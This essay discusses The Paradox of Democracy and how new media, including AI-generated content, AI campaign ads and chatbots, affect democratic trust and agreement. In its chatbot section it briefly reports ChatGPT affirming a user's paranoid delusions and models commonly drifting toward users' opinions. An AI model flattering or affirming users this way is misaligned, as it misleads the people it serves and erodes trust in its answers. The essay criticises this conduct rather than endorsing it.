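Only 24 of the articles could support conclusions about cause and effect, but their findings mostly agree, with some exceptions. In one field experiment, showing Twitter users opposing views made them more polarized, while in another, showing Facebook users news from the other side reduced their hostility towards it. A third experiment changed Americans' browser defaults to partisan news sites. This did not substantially shift their opinions, but it caused a lasting drop in their trust in the mainstream media.

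Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues could not calculate an average effect because the studies used such different methods. They instead counted the direction of each reported association, so a tiny fall in trust counts as much as a large one. The evidence of benefits may also be weaker than the evidence of harm. For outcomes such as participation and knowledge, studies that did not share their data reported 103 beneficial associations and 33 harmful ones, while studies that did share their data reported 19 and 14. None of the ten outcomes is the end of a democracy, and a country can have distrustful, polarized voters for a long time and still change its government through elections.

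Xia, Ye and Debnath (2025) have since confirmed the main results in *A Comment on "A Systematic Review of Worldwide Causal and Correlational Evidence"*. They reproduced the original findings, apart from a few minor coding errors, then screened 2,567 newer papers, up to March 2024, and added 110 of them. But more studies of the same kind do not settle the causal question. Oswald, who co-led the original review, welcomed the replication in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *The evidence is piling up* but said researchers still urgently need to find out "What causes what?"

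The results from outside the established democracies may matter most for the book. In authoritarian countries in Asia, unrestricted internet access lowered trust in the political system, and in Malaysia it reduced support for an authoritarian populist government. Most of the beneficial associations came from emerging democracies in South America, Africa and South Asia. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues warn against generalising from one political setting to another, but a simple, tentative reading is that digital media weaken whoever is in charge, which in Western Europe and the United States meant liberal democrats. If that is right, Gershberg and Illing have found a real effect but described it too narrowly, as something that happens to democracies.

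### Technological determinism

Ophir expects some readers to struggle with the book's leaning towards technological determinism, the view that technology is the main cause of social and political change. The book relies on Innis, McLuhan and Postman, who all remain contentious among scholars.

He also suggests a compromise, that new media are at least disruptive. Disruption makes an autocrat who offers stability and identity attractive, even to people who will have to give up freedoms in exchange. On this account, a new medium does its damage by making people insecure, whether or not the autocrat uses it well. That would explain how Mussolini could profit from an unsettled time with an old-fashioned newspaper. But other things also make people insecure, and with about six million Germans out of work in early 1932, it is hard to see how much the media could have added.

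Illing, who calls himself a soft determinist, would probably accept the compromise. He told WBUR that openness sometimes leads to fascism and sometimes to liberalism, with "no guarantees". That is hard to reconcile with the book's introduction, which says that the direction a democracy takes "largely depends on its tools of communication and the passions they promote". German radio pushed voters in one direction and then, within weeks of a change of government, in the other. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues give a starker contrast from Rwanda, where radio incited Hutus to massacre Tutsis in 1994 and a radio soap opera later reduced prejudice between the groups in a year-long field experiment. Radio was the medium in every case, so the difference came from the content, which McLuhan thought a distraction.

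### Ownership and money

Arc Digital's reviewer, who otherwise admires the book, finds it "a little silent" on the political economy of the media. People spend hundreds of billions of dollars trying to sway opinion, and the reviewer thinks anyone who wants to fix the problem has to ask who is spending the money and why. The reviewer mentions *Citizens United*, the 2010 Supreme Court decision that freed American companies and unions to spend without limit on independent political advertising.

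Gershberg and Illing have an answer to this objection, because they define media partly by the economic incentives that steer content. But every cable channel owner shares those incentives, and the objection is about what particular owners want. The fascist cases show how much that can matter, and an account of them that mentions only newspapers and cinema leaves out the people who decided the content. Mussolini's newspaper took money from Italian industrialists and from the French government, which wanted Italy to join the First World War. In Germany, the nationalist politician Alfred Hugenberg owned a newspaper empire and the country's largest film studio, and in 1929 he brought Hitler into a national campaign against war reparations.

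Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues lean toward the same view of the present, suggesting that most of the effects they found come from an information ecosystem run by large commercial platforms rather than from digital media as such. This is an interpretation, since there is no non-commercial platform of Facebook's size for comparison. If it is right, the remedy changes, because legislatures can alter companies' incentives but can do little about the existence of the internet.

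### Repetition and the choice of cases

Kirkus Reviews complained that Gershberg and Illing elaborate on the same paradox "again and again" in successive eras instead of developing their thesis. This may be a fair comment on the reading experience, but it is a weak objection to the argument, because anyone who claims that a pattern recurs has to show it recurring. However, six illustrations of a pattern do not explain why it turned out so differently each time, and a thesis that developed from chapter to chapter might have explained this.

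The choice of cases is a more serious problem. A historian who starts from famous crises and looks for a new medium nearby will nearly always find one, because some medium is nearly always new. Testing the claim requires cases in which democracy survived the arrival of a new medium or collapsed without one.

Some democracies survived the arrival of radio, and at least one fell before radio could have had much effect. In the 1930s the American priest Charles Coughlin broadcast conspiracy theories, and later open antisemitism, to an audience of millions. Despite the new medium, his demagogic style and an economic depression, the presidential candidate he backed in 1936 won only about 2 per cent of the vote. Britain and Sweden also took up radio quickly and remained democracies. In Poland, Marshal Józef Piłsudski overthrew the elected government in May 1926, less than a month after regular radio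 broadcasts began there, when hardly anyone could have been listening.

Gershberg and Illing can reply that they only said new media "often" undermine democratic politics, and that Coughlin was the kind of disruption they meant, even though he failed. They also include the case of America, which survived its early press. But "often" has to mean more often than democracies get into trouble anyway, and many democracies in interwar Europe were in trouble. To show that new media made trouble more likely, they would need to compare countries where a medium spread quickly with similar countries where it spread slowly. Adena and colleagues made roughly this comparison within Germany.

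Such comparisons can also help explain why some democracies cope better than others. One European study that Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues reviewed found that right-leaning digital media increased the far-right vote, especially in Southern Europe. In Northern Europe, public broadcasting and news media with high journalistic standards appeared to weaken the effect.

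## Sean Illing on AI-generated content and public information

In January 2020, almost three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Illing published an essay in Vox about what happens to a public that receives more claims than it can sort. He used the essay, *Flood the zone with shit*, to explain why Donald Trump's first impeachment had changed so few minds. The title comes from Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, who reportedly said in 2018 that the real opposition was the media rather than the Democrats, and that the way to deal with the media was "to flood the zone with shit".

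### How volume produces cynicism

Illing describes a kind of propaganda that works without "creating a consensus around any particular narrative", whereas most propaganda tries to make people believe something. Suppose a newspaper correctly reports that a minister took a bribe. The minister's allies don't have to prove him innocent. They can say that the documents are forged, that the reporter works for a rival, that the payment was legal and that everyone else took more. These stories contradict one another, but that doesn't matter, because nobody needs to believe any of them.

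Reporters then have to check each story, which takes much longer than inventing it, and their corrections spread the stories to people who had not heard them. A reader who wants to know whether the minister took the money now has to work through many claims and rebuttals.

In a passage that Political Wire (2020) reprinted, Illing expects people to respond in one of two ways. Some tune out because they are busy and sorting the claims takes effort. Others retreat to their political team and rely on sources that tell them what they want to hear. Over time, he argues, people tire of looking for the truth and stop believing that anyone can find it. He calls the result manufactured nihilism because someone creates it on purpose. The minister keeps his job even if his allies have persuaded hardly anyone of any particular claim.

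Someone who tunes out may well be a cynic, but a loyal partisan usually thinks he knows the truth and the other side is lying about it, so polarisation is poor evidence for Illing's mechanism. A fall in trust without much change of opinion is better evidence. The experiment that changed Americans' browser defaults found roughly that, although it gave people more partisan news rather than just more news.

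The mechanism depends on claims being easier to make than to check. AI-generated content widens that gap because one person with a phone can now produce in an afternoon what used to take a staff. It also lets that person fake the kind of recordings people once relied on to settle arguments.

This effect has a limit, though, because Illing already thought in 2020 that there was too much content "for anyone to process", and a reader who is already overwhelmed can't become much more so. Cheaply made content probably matters only if it reaches people or spoils their trust in evidence that used to persuade them.

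### What Illing has said about AI

The Paradox of Democracy came out five months before ChatGPT, so its history stops at social media. Illing has discussed AI many times since then on The Gray Area, usually with guests who have firm views about it.

Illing's conversation with the historian Yuval Noah Harari in September 2024 comes closest to the book's subject. Harari had just published *Nexus*, a history of information networks. Introducing him, Illing said that if the internet age has an ideology, it is the belief that more information and openness will make the world more truthful. He did not think anyone could call the results a victory for truth. The 2020 essay makes the same complaint, which fits the book's view that openness guarantees nothing.

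Harari goes further in *Nexus*, arguing that information mostly serves to connect people, whether or not it is true, and that truth is at a disadvantage because establishing it takes more work than making up fiction. One of his examples is a witch-hunting manual that sold well in the early decades of print. He describes democracy as a conversation and fears that AI will take part in it because, unlike a printing press, AI can produce ideas and make decisions. He would ban bots that pose as people.

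Harari's proposed ban on counterfeit people is a useful test of Gershberg and Illing's claim that no rule can remove the danger of free speech without removing the openness. The ban would leave citizens free to say anything to anyone, as long as they spoke as themselves. It would do some harm, because anonymous speech sometimes protects dissidents, but much less than a ban on opinions would. This comparison is an inference from the book, and Harari's proposal seems a fair example of a rule that could reduce the danger without ending the openness.

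The 2025 conversations were less about politics. In March Illing spoke to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who has long argued that AI is a collaboration among the people whose work trained it rather than a new kind of being. In April he spoke to Julia Longoria, who had made *Good Robot*, a podcast series about the beliefs of people who build AI and people who fear it. In June he spoke to James Walsh, who had reported for New York magazine on students who let chatbots do their coursework, and in December he discussed attention with the economist Brad DeLong. Of these subjects, cheating may matter most to the book's argument, because Illing wants schools to teach people how media affect them, and a student who uses a chatbot to do the assignment will learn little from the lesson.

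On 27 March 2026, Vox released Illing's conversation with the journalist Kelsey Piper. The episode summary describes a debate about AI stuck between "total panic or total shrug", and identifies the real fear as powerful systems "sliding into everything before we're ready". On 20 April he talked to Katrina Manson of Bloomberg about the Pentagon's use of AI to identify targets. The 22 May episode, with Tom Nichols, who wrote *The Death of Expertise*, was more about public information than AI. They discussed how the internet turns bad ideas into communities and why a society that cannot agree on basic facts cannot function for long.

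None of these three summaries mentions The Paradox of Democracy, and their wording may be a producer's rather than Illing's. Applying the book to AI-generated content is therefore mostly an inference, but a modest one, because Illing's 2020 essay describes how the volume of content affects the public, and AI adds to that volume.

### Slop, and who makes it

*AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem* (Weedon, François and Ponak, 2026) describes the new volume of AI-generated content as "AI slop", which usually means synthetic text, images, audio or video produced quickly and in bulk to win attention. The report, which Columbia University published in June, grew out of a March meeting of 20 people from technology companies, universities, journalism and advocacy groups.

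Its best story is about a 17-year-old in Burkina Faso. In late 2025 he was making AI videos on his phone, including one of whales falling like rain and one of lions attacking pedestrians in Paris. He then tried fake news bulletins, and in December he made one about an invented coup in France. It drew over 12 million views on Facebook, and Meta refused to take it down when the French president's office intervened. Emmanuel Macron denounced the video, which helped push the boy's page past 279,000 followers. He earned €7 from it and later sold lessons in making similar videos.

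Macron's denunciation spread the thing it was meant to stop, as Illing says corrections often do. But nobody manufactured this nihilism. Bannon wanted to disable the press, whereas the boy wanted money and had little interest in France. Weedon and colleagues think most slop has a commercial motive. Advertising rates help explain this. A thousand YouTube views reportedly bring in about $1 in Pakistan and $5 to $7 in the United States, so it pays to target Americans from a cheaper country. If slop can now flood the media without a strategist behind it, exposing strategists will do less good, and changing what platforms pay for may do more. YouTube has already stopped sharing advertising revenue with channels that plainly automate slop.

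Renée DiResta, a researcher who took part in the meeting, argued that slop can also give camouflage to people who do have a strategy. In January 2026 the White House posted a photograph of the arrest of the civil rights lawyer Nekima Levy Armstrong, altered to darken her skin and make her appear to be crying, without labeling it as altered. DiResta thinks a year of cartoonish political AI images had made it easier for officials to dismiss the picture as a meme. In this case the volume of AI images lowers the standard by which people judge a picture from their government, without exhausting them.

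The same tools have helped people whom governments were trying to silence. The Belarusian opposition ran a chatbot as a virtual candidate, and one opposition member joked that it could speak freely without risking arrest. When Turkish authorities jailed the opposition leader Ekrem İmamoğlu, his party used AI to deliver a speech in his voice to thousands of demonstrators. Venezuelan media organisations had AI presenters read human journalists' work to shield the journalists from a crackdown. Gershberg and Illing would recognise this pattern, in which dissidents and fraudsters use the same medium.

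The Columbia report says that evidence of systemic harm to democracy from slop "remains uneven and difficult to measure", and it cites research suggesting that people made little use of generative AI for large-scale misinformation in the 2024 elections. Researchers also lack the data to tell whether slop has done such harm, partly because Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for studying public Facebook posts, in August 2024.

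The proceedings of an expert meeting also don't measure what voters believe. They show that slop is cheap to make, that it is profitable and that some of it reaches millions of people, but not what it displaces. That matters because a fake history video does no new damage if it replaces another one.

The decline of Sora, an OpenAI app devoted to AI-made video, suggests that people's appetite for such content is limited. Its users peaked at around a million and then fell by more than half, and in March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would shut the app down. AI-made videos seem to do better when they appear among other content in an ordinary feed, where viewers have not chosen them and may not notice that they are synthetic.

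### AI advertisements in the 2026 midterms

American political campaigns had been wary of AI but adopted it quickly in 2026. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026), published in Fortune, reported that the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, had found 220 campaign videos made at least partly with AI by 11 October. Spending on them exceeded $137 million, compared with less than $50,000 in 2024. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026), a Nieman Lab item based on Poynter's reporting, later put the total at $187 million. About 90 per cent of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups.

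These totals combine very different uses of AI. In some of the videos, AI only replaced stock footage, such as a shot of a handshake. Another video, from the campaign of Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for a Texas Senate seat, showed his opponent James Talarico writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering a monologue on God and gender that he never gave.

The count is also too low, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). The researchers follow news reports about AI ads, search for ads with an AI disclaimer and look for AI visuals in the ads they already track. They found that more than 70 per cent of the videos disclosed no use of AI, but the true share is likely to be higher because ads with a disclaimer are easier to find.

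The figures are weaker evidence of a flood than they look. By October, average spending per video was about $620,000. A campaign with that much money could always buy airtime, and 220 videos across a national election are too few to overwhelm anyone's attention. AI gave Paxton a better tool for ordinary deception, a cheap way to fake an opponent's words.

Spending measures how hard campaigns pushed the ads, not how the ads affected voters. Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan project, told Fortune that voters may be tempted to conclude "I'm not going to believe anything", which is almost exactly the mechanism Illing describes. The Texas Tribune (2026) quotes a similar forecast from Ernesto Calvo, a political scientist at the University of Maryland, that AI images will in time desensitise voters to the importance of accurate information. Both are expert predictions. The ads may also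 hurt the campaigns that use them, and FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* points to growing evidence that they do.

To test the prediction about cynicism, researchers would have to show similar groups of voters the same attack, made with AI for one group and without it for the other. They would then ask both groups what they thought of the candidate and how far they trusted campaign footage in general. If Illing is right, the use of AI should affect voters' trust in footage more than their opinion of the candidate.

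### Could chatbots restore agreement?

People use AI to check claims as well as to produce them, and Eric Levitz argued in Vox's *AI could reverse social media’s worst consequence* (March 2026) that the checking may matter more. He builds on the philosopher Dan Williams and the former Vox writer Dylan Matthews. In *Pro-social media*, Matthews calls social media a "diverging" technology because each user gets a version of reality that may contradict a neighbour's. On this view, chatbots are "converging" because they tend to give everyone much the same answer, which tends to match what experts think.

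Some evidence supports Levitz. One study examined more than 1.6 million fact-checking requests that X users made to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, or to its rival Perplexity. The two chatbots usually agreed and rarely disagreed strongly. Grok also agreed with professional fact-checkers about as often as they agreed with one another, but only when the researchers used its developer interface, not the version on X that the public used. In a 2024 experiment, people who believed conspiracy theories became less convinced of them after debating them with a chatbot, and the change lasted.

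Illing also gives two reasons to expect more of this. First, AI companies sell their models to law firms and banks, which will not pay for entertaining falsehoods. Second, a chatbot will privately answer a sceptic's tenth question as politely as the first, so he can change his mind without losing face.

Illing's essay suggests another reason, which may be better than either. The flood works because checking a claim takes much more effort than lying, and people give up when the effort is too great. A chatbot that can compare the minister's four excuses in ten seconds removes much of that effort. AI makes floods easier to produce, but if the chatbot's answers are good, it also helps people withstand them.

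The psychologists Brady and Finkel dispute the claim about money in *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*. When a product is free and advertisers pay for it, they argue, the company makes money by capturing attention, as social media companies do. Levitz foresaw this objection and argued that it is hard to make a model biased or irrational in personal conversations without damaging the accuracy that businesses pay for.

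That reply is persuasive about facts but much less so about flattery. A model can summarise case law perfectly for a lawyer and still tell her that her suspicions about her brother-in-law are very perceptive. Levitz himself describes a man whose paranoid delusions ChatGPT began to affirm after months of conversation. Such cases are rare, but models commonly drift towards a user's opinions in milder ways, and companies have not managed to stop this. A company that depends on advertising would have less reason to try. Brady and Finkel's objection therefore stands, and it implies that the outcome depends more on who pays for chatbots than on the technology itself.

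Levitz also points out that chatbots help people who ask, while most people probably absorb politics from whatever they happen to see. This matters for the flood because people who have already tuned out won't ask. He adds that chatbots are taking revenue from the news organisations they rely on. A chatbot can compare the minister's excuses once a newspaper has exposed the bribe, but if the newspaper has closed, the chatbot cannot discover the bribe in its place.

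### Whether AI widens or concentrates control

AI is hard to place in Gershberg and Illing's history because it resembles cheap printing in some ways and radio in others. Illing objects to the phrase "the media" because it lumps together things with different incentives, and the term "AI" does the same. A video generator and a chatbot may run on similar technology, but they have opposite effects on who controls communication.

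AI generators let more people make persuasive material than before, but a handful of platforms still decide how widely it spreads. With a generator, a teenager in Ouagadougou could alarm France, and a banned opposition could field a candidate. The teenager still needed Facebook to show his video to anyone, and it stayed up because Meta decided it should.

Chatbots concentrate control further, because a few companies build the ones most people use. In January 2026, Grok's answer about the killing of Renée Good by an immigration agent in Minnesota contradicted Musk and agreed with mainstream news reports. Six months earlier, after a misguided update, Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". Levitz takes the first episode as a hopeful sign and the second as a warning against reading too much into the first. Together they suggest that a single company's update can change overnight the answers that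 millions of people receive.

Commercial pressure may limit such changes, since xAI had good reason to undo that one. A government that controlled the companies would face much less of that pressure. In Levitz's worst case, an authoritarian state programs the main chatbots to confirm its version of events, much as the Nazis used German radio after inheriting it.

Even the hopeful outcome is awkward for the book. Levitz compares chatbots to American television in the 1960s, when roughly 90 per cent of viewers watched one of three networks' newscasts on a given evening. That system produced broad agreement on facts, but he adds that it helped the government wage a war based on lies. Williams, quoted by the Ukrainian news site Hvylya, similarly warns that expert opinion is "often biased and wrong" and that chatbots might reduce the diversity of views in society.

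Gershberg and Illing think that was democracy in name only, so if chatbots brought back the old agreement, they would make democracy safer partly by making it less democratic. People would still be better off than viewers in the 1960s, who could hardly answer the newsreader. Someone who thinks the chatbot is wrong can still publish his reasons, as long as a platform will carry them and other people read them instead of asking the chatbot what to think.
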